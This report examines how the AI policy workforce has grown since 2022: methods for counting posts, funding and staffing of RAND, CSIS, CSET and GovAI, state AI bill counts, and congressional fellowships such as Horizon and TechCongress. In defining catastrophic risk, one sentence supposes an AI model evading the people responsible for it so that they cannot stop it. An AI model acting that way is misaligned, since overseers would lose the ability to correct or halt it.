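# The growth of the AI policy workforce in think tanks and legislatures since 2022

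## Who counts as an AI policy worker, and where things stood in 2022

AI policy covers which AI systems companies may sell, how governments may use them, who is responsible for the harm they cause, and what developers of the most capable models must do to prevent disasters. People work on it in think tanks, legislators' offices, parliamentary research services, and regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office. The field was small when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, think tanks have opened AI programmes, fellowships have placed more technologists in Congress and federal agencies, and parliaments have looked for expertise of their own.

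There appears to be no census of this workforce, only partial counts made for different purposes. Fellowships count the fellows they place, think tanks list their staff, and a few researchers have tried to count everyone who works on the most serious AI risks. These figures can be compared only once it is clear whom each one includes.

### The boundaries of the workforce

The AI policy workforce consists of people paid to research, draft, advise on or enforce public policy about AI. It excludes company lobbyists, as well as engineers who only build or run AI tools, even in government. At a tax agency, for example, it includes an employee who writes the agency's rules for chatbots but not a programmer who installs one.

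Whether someone counts as an AI policy worker depends on the work they do, not on their job title or who pays their salary. A congressional aide who handles AI alongside nine other subjects counts only for the fraction of her time she spends on AI. A think-tank researcher whose salary comes from a fellowship organisation counts as fully as one paid by the think tank. A lawyer at the European Commission counts if she interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, or prepares cases under it, but one who reviews a text on AI twice a year adds almost nothing to the total. Policy researchers at AI companies are harder to classify, because the same person may publish a study of regulation one month and lobby officials for a favourable rule the next.

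### Heads, hours and years

A headcount can mislead when it includes people like the aide with ten subjects. The usual correction is to convert it into full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time worker or several part-timers whose hours add up to one. If ten aides each spend a tenth of the week on AI, the headcount is ten AI policy workers and the FTE count is one. Headcount better measures how many offices have somebody to ask about AI, while FTEs better measure how much work gets done.

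Time adds a further difficulty. A stock is the number of people in post on a given date, and a flow is the number who enter or leave in a year. Simple arithmetic links them:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + entrants − leavers

If an office has 20 staff on 1 January, and 8 people join and 5 leave during the year, it has 23 staff on 31 December. Adding the new arrivals to the opening count without subtracting the departures would give 28. This error is easy to make with fellowships. A programme that takes ten people a year for one-year terms will have had 40 fellows after four years, but only ten at any one time. The other 30 may have left the field, or they may have policy jobs where another employer already counts them.

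Double counting can also occur on a single date. The Horizon Fellowship is an American programme that pays specialists in emerging technology to work for a limited term in government or at a think tank. If Horizon places a fellow at a think tank, Horizon lists her among its fellows and the think tank lists her among its staff, so adding the two figures counts her twice. The solution is to count fellows only where they work and to treat Horizon's figure as information about how they got there. This requires a list of placements, not just a total.

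### Catastrophic risk, and the posts that deal with it

Only some of this work concerns catastrophic risk, which is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or to a lasting loss of human control. The term covers both misuse, such as a group using a model to help design a pathogen, and the system's own behaviour, such as a model evading the people responsible for it so that they cannot stop it. It does not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or copyright, though legislators pay these issues a lot of attention.

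A focused post is one that deals mainly with catastrophic risk from AI. A hypothetical advertisement for one might read: "Policy analyst, frontier AI. You will draft proposals for mandatory tests before release, brief committee staff on how a developer would detect a loss of control, and assess whether the most capable new models could help someone make biological weapons."

In a partial post, catastrophic risk is one AI subject among several. An invented advertisement for one might read: "Technology adviser to a state senator. You will cover children's use of chatbots, election deepfakes, automated hiring, data-centre permits and the safety of frontier models." If this adviser divides her time evenly among the five subjects, she adds one FTE to the AI policy workforce and a fifth of an FTE to the work on catastrophic risk. In a legislative session full of chatbot bills, she could end up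 spending no time on catastrophic risk.

The word "safety" in a job title does not identify a focused post, because it has more than one meaning in politics. In October 2026 New York's governor signed restrictions on how companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, may treat children. The Associated Press (2026), in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, quoted the head of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, who called the measure the country's strongest "kids' AI safety bill". An official who enforces that law works on AI safety in an ordinary sense of the phrase, but does not necessarily work on catastrophic risk.

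### The field in 2022

Several institutions were already working on AI or technology policy when ChatGPT appeared. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studied AI as part of its work on technology and national security. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of the University of Oxford, focused on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. The TechCongress fellowship placed technologists in congressional offices.

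Legislatures had some technical advice of their own from technology assessment, which is expert study of a technology's likely effects, written for legislators. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took up part of the old task in 2019 with a science and technology team that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Germany has kept its equivalent office, which produced a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. These bodies cover science and technology at large, and an analyst there might have spent 2022 on vaccines or batteries, so their staff numbers are a poor measure of how many people worked on AI.

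The closest thing to a headcount for 2022 is Stephen McAleese's estimate that about 100 FTEs worked on non-technical AI safety, meaning governance, policy and supporting work that aims to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked full time on the subject. The total was 86, with a range of 41 to 203, which he rounded up to 100. He counted ten people each at CSET, GovAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, so nearly a quarter of the 86 worked for the last two, which are AI companies that the rules would bind.

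Some entries were guesses, and readers challenged them. One objected that CSET was not a safety organisation and had only a few researchers on the subject; with corrections elsewhere in the list, he put the total nearer 55. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* offers a partial cross-check. One of its estimates gives a mean of 100 FTEs in AI governance and strategy, with a 90% confidence range of 48 to 268. Another gives a mean of 81, with a range of 36 to 193. The two means are fairly close, which is mildly reassuring, but the second is not independent support because it reuses McAleese's data with slightly different categories. Both ranges are wide enough to include a field of fifty people or one of nearly two hundred.

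The figure of 100 is best read as a rough baseline for people outside government who worked mainly on the most serious risks, not as the size of the whole AI policy workforce in 2022. McAleese's list for that year included no government bodies, so it left out congressional aides, Government Accountability Office analysts and the European Commission officials working on the AI Act. Nobody seems to have counted them. The figure is also not directly comparable with McAleese's 2025 count of about 500, which includes public offices that did not exist in 2022.

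### What raised demand after ChatGPT

State legislators were introducing AI bills before ChatGPT was released. A Virginia Commonwealth University study of these bills from 2019 to 2024 describes an acceleration, although few became law. The number jumped in early 2024, when BSA, a software industry group, counted 407 AI-related bills in more than 40 states by 7 February, up from 67 a year earlier. Nearly half of the bills addressed deepfakes. *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (Axios, 2024) attributed the increase to the speed of AI development and the absence of federal rules.

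Legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the middle of the year, according to Transformer. Transformer does not say who made the count, and other totals published in 2026 differ. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, had already reported 1,561 bills in 45 states by March, using a tracker from MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for clients. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), from the Free State Foundation, cites a National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracker that listed over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., in the same month.

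The most recent total comes from Engine, a startup policy group. Its *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states, when most legislatures were finishing their work for the year. This figure is better to use than 1,346, but Engine may have relied on MultiState, since both give 45 states, in which case the two figures are not independent.

The trackers disagree because they count different bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes study committees, budget items that encourage AI investment, driverless cars and facial recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop and deploy AI. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites NCSL's own series on private-sector bills, and Colorado Legislative Council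 Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026) includes NCSL's data on health bills.

| Source | Bills included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | under 200 | 635 | 1,208 |
| IAPP, from NCSL | Private-sector AI | 86 | not given | 589 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Private-sector development and deployment | not given | not given | 210 |
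| Colorado Legislative Council Staff, from NCSL | AI and health | 15 | not given | 168 |

For 2025, the broadest total is almost six times the Future of Privacy Forum's. The growth rates are much closer. MultiState's series and NCSL's private-sector series both rose between six- and sevenfold in two years, and health bills rose even faster. The increase therefore appears whichever definition is used, although each total depends on it. Adding yearly totals can also count the same proposal twice, because in 21 of the states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, bills that failed in 2025 lapsed and had to be reintroduced.

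Many of those who publicise these numbers have an interest in them. Trade associations cite the volume of bills to argue for a single national law. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, makes this argument and reports AI bills in nearly every state with an active session, but gives no total. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) responded to the Trump administration's version of the argument by noting that 136 of the 1,136 bills in an earlier MultiState count for 2025 became law, and that only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of bills MultiState tracked rose by 90%, from 635 to 1,208, while the number enacted rose by less than half, from 99 to 145.

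Even a bill that fails creates work for staff, who have to draft it, read it, compare it with existing law and advise members how to vote. A bill that passes also needs people to enforce it. New York's chatbot law lets the attorney general sue developers, and Illinois has passed a requirement for independent audits of certain large frontier developers. No published ratio converts bill counts into jobs, and one aide can handle a dozen near-identical deepfake bills in the time a single frontier-model bill takes. The counts show that legislators wanted more done about AI, but not that legislatures hired anyone to do it.

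In Congress, the pressure on staff has been less orderly. Samuel Hammond of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. The midterm elections of November 2026 probably added to the pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a select panel on AI. Such a panel would need its own staff, but some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

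## How think tanks built AI programmes

When aides asked Samuel Hammond for ideas on AI, they were consulting a think tank, an organisation that researches policy questions and briefs officials on its findings. Several think tanks have built AI programmes, and their early steps are similar. A donor commits money, often letting the head of the organisation decide how to spend it. The organisation appoints a director, who recruits senior researchers to lead each subject, and they take on junior researchers and fellows. The programme can start publishing and briefing officials long before it is fully staffed.

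### From the first grant to a full staff

RAND, a large American research organisation, is the clearest example. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He put the money into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October 2023. According to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), Matheny spread this gift more widely, also supporting RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies.

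Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million for the training programme and the research fund (Open Philanthropy, 2024). RAND received $6 million in August 2024, and Matheny allocated all of it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which works on AI policy, according to a grant record from Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy (*RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, 2024). RAND received another $2.5 million in May 2025 for the same mix of purposes as the October 2023 gift, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). The five gifts total $27 million over 25 months. This total is a poor guide to the budget of RAND's AI programme, because part of it went to China studies and the graduate school, and other donors may have contributed to the programme.

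RAND later merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which covered AI security and biosecurity, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The two centres had grown to about 75 full-time staff in less than three years, according to a RAND job advertisement, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. CAST's founding director, Sella Nevo, came from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning to forecast floods, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). Under him are the heads of AI policy, AI security, biological risk, and the overlap between AI and biology, listed on RAND's *Staff* page. Below that level, RAND has advertised for a senior research lead for AI security, who is responsible for two teams with more than 15 researchers between them.

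CAST advises the US government and AI companies on how to build data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It also tests whether AI models can help someone design and make dangerous biological products. Nevo told RAND in July 2026 that this testing had begun three years earlier, when the models "couldn't really do much".

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on security and foreign policy, moved faster. It opened its Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies on 3 April 2023 (*Launch Event*, 2023). MeriTalk reported that Romesh Wadhwani, a technology entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, had committed $5 million. CSIS already employed the new director, Gregory Allen, so it didn't need to search for one. On 21 June, 11 weeks after the opening, Senator Chuck Schumer launched his approach to AI legislation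 at CSIS. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page lists the event among the centre's early work. The event shows how quickly the programme became visible, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the programme hired, because an established think tank can attract a senior senator without an AI centre.

The largest single sum went to CSET at Georgetown University. It started with a $55 million grant, according to Webiography's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024), a repost of an older news story. CSET's first director, Matheny, who later ran RAND, said at the launch, "There's huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply."

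| Programme | Started | Earlier staff figure | Latest staff figure | Known money | Stated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND CAST | about 2023, as two centres | not given | about 75, in an advertisement online in 2026 | $6m gift to TASP in 2024, plus part of $21m in other gifts | AI policy, AI security, biosecurity |
| CSIS Wadhwani Center | April 2023 | not given | not given | $5m commitment at launch | AI and US national security |
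| CSET | before 2022 | not given | not given | $55m grant at launch | Emerging technology and security |
| GovAI | 2016, by its own account | about 20, start of 2024 | 40, end of 2025 | $11.9m spent in 2025 | Frontier AI risks and regulation, AI agents, economic effects |

The money column mixes gifts, multi-year commitments and a year's spending, so readers cannot use it to rank the programmes by size. The table also leaves out many think tanks that work on AI policy, including Carnegie, Brookings and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, and the Centre for Future Generations and interface in Europe.

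Think tanks on the American right have AI researchers too. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's agenda, proposed hiring AI experts faster, using AI more widely in federal agencies, and giving more money to the offices that track where the technology is heading. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works, has hired at least one former GovAI fellow and published a paper by a GovAI researcher on how the Labor Department could study AI's effect on jobs.

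### What a post costs

GovAI's spending allows a rough estimate. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025 and about 60% of that went on staff, including the fellows on its three-month programme. GovAI had about 30 full-time staff at the start of the year and 40 at the end, or 35 on average. Its 81 fellows worked a quarter of a year each and so add about 20 FTEs, for a total of about 55:

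staff costs per FTE = $7.1 million ÷ 55 ≈ $130,000

total spending per FTE = $11.9 million ÷ 55 ≈ $215,000

The difference between the two figures is spending on rent, travel, events, lawyers and other overheads. It was unusually large in 2025 because GovAI had to fit out a new London office. In 2024, GovAI spent $6.07 million and had about 25 staff on average and 36 fellows, which the same calculation puts at about $180,000 per FTE. The averages for both years probably understate the cost of an experienced researcher, because they include fellows and junior support staff.

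RAND's pay is in a similar range. JobsGlitch's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate/Specialist* lists a CAST research post at $111,000 to $183,000, excluding benefits and office space. If CSIS's costs were similar to GovAI's in 2025, Wadhwani's $5 million would pay for one person for about 23 years, or a team of five for four to five years. At the same cost per person, CSET's $55 million would pay for a team of 25 for about ten years.

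### New posts and new titles

A think tank may staff a new centre with people it already employs. Gregory Allen joined CSIS from the Department of Defense in 2022, the year before the Wadhwani Center opened, and a speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes him as both the center's director and a senior fellow in CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program. His directorship was therefore at least partly a new title for an existing employee. CSIS also said that he would "recruit and lead a staff of technology experts", which suggests further posts. Without staff lists from before and after April 2023, outsiders cannot tell how many of those experts already worked at CSIS.

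New AI posts are harder to count at RAND. CAST draws on researchers from across the organisation and on students at its graduate school, and RAND says most people can work for it full- or part-time. An analyst who moves part of her week from missile defence to CAST adds to the work on AI without filling a new post. The 75 full-time staff are more likely to represent real growth, since the two original centres were new, but some may have transferred from other RAND teams.

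Not all 75 work on AI policy, either. Whoever fills the advertised operations post will manage ten operations and administrative staff. Some of CAST's researchers study biological dangers that do not depend on AI, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). Listing TASP and Meselson alongside CAST would also count the same people twice.

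GovAI's figures are easier to interpret because the whole organisation works on AI, so every researcher it adds is a new AI policy worker. However, its count of 40 includes visiting researchers on one-year terms as well as permanent staff. Some of its people also spend part or all of their time on loan to bodies such as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which might list them too.

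Fellowship totals also overlap. One 2024 fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had also taken part in GovAI's winter programme that year, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*. Adding the two organisations' cohorts would count this person twice, as can happen with Horizon fellows. Another 2024 IAPS fellow went on to a position at GovAI and a third went to Microsoft, according to IAPS.

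### GovAI's growth and its fellowship

GovAI traces its origin to 2016, although EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022) dates its founding within the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to 2018. It left the university in 2021, which GovAI says gave it more flexibility in hiring and fundraising. The charity Effective Ventures then handled its legal and financial administration until 2024, when GovAI set up independent entities in the United States and the United Kingdom. GovAI then needed its own staff for that work, and its operations team more than doubled in 2024.

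Its annual reports give the longest run of comparable figures for any of these programmes:

| Year | Three-month fellows | Applications | Full-time staff at year end | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | not given | not given | not given |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | about 20 | $3.9m |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 30 | $6.07m |
| 2025 | 74 or 81 | 18,000 | 40 | $11.9m |

GovAI's report gives two totals for its full-time fellowship in 2025. The figure is 74 people in the director's introduction and 81 in the section on training, where it is described as a 125% increase on the previous year. GovAI does not explain the difference. The higher figure fits its growth calculations, including its description of a planned rise to about 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%. On either count, the programme at least doubled in a year and grew more than sixfold in three years.

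Each GovAI fellow spends three months on a research project of their choice under a supervisor. Seminars and question sessions with experts cover the rest of the field, and fellows meet people who may later employ them. GovAI ran two British cohorts in 2025, starting in January and July, and its first American cohort in Washington from October. It had been working towards a larger American presence since at least 2024, when its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* set out a plan to hire one or two researchers in Washington.

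GovAI had about 28 applicants for each fellowship place in 2023 and about 270 in 2024. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes more mid- and late-career applicants who wanted to move from neighbouring fields. The ratio fell slightly in 2025, to between 220 and 245 applications per place, because GovAI added fellows faster than applications grew. Some of those 18,000 applications may come from people who applied to more than one cohort, and an application is weak evidence of whether someone could do the work. Still, a lack of interested beginners is plainly not limiting the field's size.

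Fellows stay for only three months, so the programme's lasting contribution depends on where they go next. According to GovAI, about 60% of alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. The rest were mostly in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical work on AI safety. At the same rate, about 49 of the 81 fellows from 2025 would have longer-term roles in AI governance a year after finishing.

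Some of the 49 would not count as AI policy workers, because GovAI's alumni also take jobs at AI companies. Fellows from 2024 went to the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and the UK's technology department, to think tanks including RAND and the French Center for AI Safety, and to Google DeepMind. Fellows from 2025 went to employers including the UK AI Security Institute, the Institute for Law and AI, and Anthropic. GovAI names these employers but does not say how many fellows joined each, so the split between government, think tanks and companies is unknown.

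It is also unclear how many alumni would have entered the field without the fellowship. In a 2024 survey, alumni estimated that, on average, it had brought their careers forward by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. People who enjoyed a programme and found work afterwards are likely to overestimate its effect, and no comparison with rejected applicants is available to check their estimates.

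GovAI also offers longer, one-year visiting positions as Research Scholars to people it wants to develop further. It supported 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and three former scholars joined its more permanent staff as research fellows in 2025. Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can use control over computing hardware to regulate AI, arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience. Over about two years, he became a scholar and then a staff researcher, and left to lead a group at RAND.

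### What limits growth

Heim's move is a success for GovAI's training work but a loss for its research team. Two of his colleagues left for Anthropic in the same period. One had helped to found the independent GovAI and led its partnerships, and the other had turned the fellowship from a loosely organised group of four into a large programme. GovAI had 25 people when it reported these losses, so replacing all three meant hiring more than a tenth of its team.

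Pay makes such losses hard to prevent. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. CAST's advertised range for a research resident tops out at $183,000, and salaries for most federal employees are capped at $195,200. Policy staff at AI companies may earn less than engineers, in which case the comparison exaggerates the gap for a typical think-tank researcher. It is more accurate for the technically trained people CAST wants for AI security work. Researchers who leave for government jobs still remain in the AI policy workforce.

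Senior people are harder to find than junior ones. In 2024, GovAI was considering a new head of training, but only if it could find "an exceptional candidate". It eventually promoted Valerie Belu, whom it had hired early that year to manage the fellowships. Larger cohorts also need more experienced researchers to supervise them, and GovAI has had to recruit supervisors from outside. Employers in the field were also struggling to fill jobs in communications, fundraising, operations and programme management, so GovAI planned a separate track for people with experience in any of these areas for summer 2026.

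Short grants make it harder to offer experienced people a secure job. RAND's private money came in repeated gifts, and Jobera lists several CAST posts, including a research lead, as fixed-term. GovAI has had more notice of its income. In 2024 it expected Open Philanthropy to commit enough to cover most of its costs for two years. Other grants are much smaller. The $441,613 in Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) would have paid for about two weeks of GovAI's spending that year.

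GovAI has tried to reduce its dependence on a few large donors, but progress has been slow. It expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and a year later it expected to do so in 2025. The dependence is a practical risk because an organisation that has just doubled its spending must raise twice as much money every year to keep the same staff.

### Cuts and closures

RAND cut more than 11% of its worldwide workforce on 21 October 2025, according to Briefly's news digest *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*. RAND had 2,396 employees in 2023, so the cut probably came to more than 260 jobs. State records in LayoffTracker's *RAND Corp layoffs in 2025* confirm 73 of them at its Santa Monica headquarters. RAND gave no reason and did not publish a breakdown, so CAST's share of the losses, if any, is unknown. Donors fund much of CAST's research, which may have protected it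 from pressure on RAND's federal income. CAST was advertising new posts in 2026.

The Wilson Center in Washington fared much worse. *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* (Bravender, 2025) described it as "a shell of its former self" after the Trump administration targeted it in a drive to shrink the government. The cuts hit the whole institution and were not aimed at its technology work.

At the end of 2024, 52% of American nonprofits planned to hire in the coming year, but by the first half of 2025 the share had dropped to 38%, according to Urban Institute surveys reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The share planning layoffs rose from 3% to 7%, and reached 15% among organisations whose funding had been disrupted. But GovAI, which had private donors and worked on a subject in demand, added ten staff during 2025 and had another six due to start in January 2026.

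## How technology fellowships place staff in Congress and federal agencies

A congressional office that wants an AI expert may not have the money to hire one. A placement fellowship pays the expert and lends her to the office for a limited term. The host office decides what she works on. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association with its own congressional fellowship, tells its fellows that the host office only has to provide a desk.

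Horizon places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, while TechCongress works mainly with Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older fellowship that places scientists and engineers in government, and in 2023 it recruited an extra cohort to advise Congress on AI.

### From application to the next job

Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, which reproduces Horizon's call. Candidates answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November. Applicants must show knowledge of a technology, whether through a job, a degree or private study, but they don't need policy experience. They choose between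 Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, except that junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks.

Training is part-time and online from January to March, so fellows can keep their jobs while they learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship, says the training lasts ten weeks. The cohort then meets in Washington for a weekend with people who already work in technology policy.

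The fellows look for a host in April and May. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but fellows decide where to apply and offices decide whom to take. Most fellows receive several offers. Horizon claimed a 100% placement rate in January 2026 and "nearly 100%" in its later call, so at least one fellow has probably failed to find a host.

A Horizon fellow who applied in August 2026 would typically start work in the summer of 2027. Fellows serve for 12 months and may get a second term; junior fellows serve for six months. Base pay is $78,000 for a junior fellow, $130,000 for a fellow and at least $190,000 for a senior fellow, a grade that Horizon has just added for people with 12 or more years of experience. Stipends for benefits and professional development add $20,000, so a mid-level fellow costs about $150,000 a year before relocation and Horizon's overheads.

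A year is a long time for an agency to wait for help with a new AI model, so Horizon runs a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship that sends experienced people to executive-branch offices as soon as it can. Some regular fellows move from one host to another. Brian O'Neil, a 2025 Horizon fellow who had studied biological threats, was due to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, before joining the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*.

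After leaving their old jobs, TechCongress fellows attend a three-week orientation on how Congress works and then interview with offices and committees. For the January 2024 round, the program sought fellows with two to six years' experience and senior fellows with at least eight, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a 2023 forum post that collected several fellowship announcements. Placements lasted 10 to 12 months.

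A fellowship can lead to a staff job in Congress. Connor Sandagata spent his 2025 fellowship working on AI and science policy for Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming then hired him as a policy adviser on AI, export controls and data centre permits, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reports. Her office had hosted one fellow from the programme in 2023 and another in 2025. Rounds took a new fellow in 2026, also to work on AI.

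The House Foreign Affairs Committee also hired a fellow it had hosted. Rahul Hebbar worked on export controls there as a fellow in 2025 and joined the committee's staff afterwards. The committee took another fellow in 2026 to work on export controls and semiconductors. In both cases, Congress gained a staff member and kept the temporary place open for someone else. An office could also take a free fellow every year instead of paying for its own expert. The House Judiciary Committee's Democratic staff, for example, hosted fellows on antitrust in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

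### Why an outsider may work in a government office

Federal offices generally may not let private organisations pay for official work, because a donor who covered an official's salary could expect favours in return. Placement fellowships depend on exceptions to this rule, which differ between Congress and the agencies.

The House of Representatives allows outside fellows on the understanding that the placement is educational and that the fellow does not work on the sponsor's behalf. Under Senate Rule 41, someone who is not on the government's payroll may work full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year only if they agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct as an employee would.

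Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, federal agencies can borrow an employee from a university or an eligible non-profit for up to two years, and extend the loan for up to two more. The lender can keep paying the employee's salary. Federal conflict-of-interest law still applies to borrowed employees, so they may not handle government matters in which they have a financial stake.

The AAAS applicant agreement requires fellows to choose freely among the placements they are offered and to give no special consideration to any outside body that supports them, including AAAS itself and whoever funds the stipend. Fellows answer to their host office and to the ethics rules of its agency or chamber. Horizon also leaves supervising and directing the work entirely to the host.

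A fellow who drafted a clause at her sponsor's request would break these rules, but the rules do much less to limit how sponsors select fellows. A sponsor still decides who becomes a fellow even if it never gives an instruction, and critics have focused on the donors behind that choice.

### Cohort sizes since 2022

Horizon has grown steadily. TechCongress has repeatedly aimed to grow and has stayed at about the size it was.

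| Year | Horizon fellows | TechCongress fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 | not given |
| 2023 | 20 | 19 named, goal of 24 |
| 2024 | more than 45 in 2024 and 2025 together | one cohort, size not given |
| 2025 | see 2024 | 14 |
| 2026 | 35 planned | 15, goal of 20 |

More than 80 Horizon fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022, according to a January 2026 job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Subtracting the 35 fellows from 2022 and 2023 leaves more than 45 for 2024 and 2025, or about 23 a year if those two cohorts were similar in size. The total of more than 80 does not include the 35 people Horizon was training for 2026.

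The same advertisement gives larger numbers that do not measure placements. Horizon says the fellowship has helped "100+" experts into roles, a total it could reach only by including people still in training. It also claims to have supported more than 1,000 people through events, career advice and headhunting, which could include someone who attended one workshop.

The Horizon fellowship began as Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, and Horizon appears to count Open Philanthropy's class of 15 as its first. Ten of those fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Across the class, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. One of the two in Congress, Max Katz, an astrophysicist from the chip company NVIDIA, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office and supported the Senate AI Caucus. Horizon has placed many more people in government since then, but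 the current split between Congress, agencies and think tanks is unclear.

Some of the 15 were already in the field. Di Cooke had completed a research fellowship at GovAI before joining CSIS, and Joseph Keller had been an AAAS fellow before joining Brookings.

Horizon told job applicants that a shortage of its own staff was its biggest obstacle to further expansion. A lack of host offices seems to be less of a constraint. In IEEE-USA's experience, Congress has always had more openings than fellows to fill them, although not every office wants a fellow.

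TechCongress says a Knight Foundation grant was meant to raise its intake from 16 to 24 fellows a year. It expected to place 24 in 2023 but named 19, ten in *Announcing Our January 2023 Fellows* and nine in *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023). In 2024 it replaced the two yearly classes with one, for reasons that included a better experience for fellows and time for its staff to plan. The next two classes, of 14 and 15 fellows, were larger than either 2023 class but smaller than the two combined.

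TechCongress also opened its 2026 fellowship to experts in climate technology, criminal justice, space science and digital services. It still placed five fewer people than it wanted.

A growing share of the fellows work on AI. Four of the nine fellows in the June 2023 class had AI among their listed subjects. In 2025 it was eight of 14, and in 2026 nine of 15, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* for that year. These numbers are small, and the subject lists don't show how much time a fellow spends on each subject. Some fellows also don't work on policy. La Chiara Landrum helps the House Appropriations Committee keep better track of its own proceedings, which falls outside AI policy. Evan Straka covers AI's effect on jobs for Senator Mark Warner but also helps develop AI tools for staff, so only part of his work is AI policy.

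AAAS is difficult to fit into the same table because its main fellowship covers every branch of science, and a fellow might work on fisheries rather than AI. It created its AI cohort in response to the sudden interest in AI in 2023. More than 130 scientists and engineers applied in two weeks, according to the trade publication Knowledgespeak, and those AAAS chose had another two weeks to leave their jobs and move to Washington. Many experts were evidently willing to serve, but one recruitment round does not show whether AAAS has placed more AI specialists in each year since.

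Horizon and TechCongress together had 39 known fellows in 2023 and about 50 in 2026, a rise of roughly 28%. GovAI's three-month fellowship at least tripled in size between 2023 and 2025. Placing someone in a government office for a year takes longer and costs more, and each new fellow needs an office willing to host them.

### How many fellows and former fellows are still in policy

A yearly intake has to be converted into a stock before anyone can compare it with a staff list. If cohorts stay the same size, the calculation is simple:

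fellows in post = fellows who start each year × average term in years

Once its 2026 cohort of 35 had started, Horizon would have had 35 fellows in post if terms lasted one year, and about 58 if all of the roughly 23 fellows from 2025 had stayed for a second year. Junior fellows on six-month terms would lower both figures. TechCongress adds up to 15 fellows, all of them in Congress.

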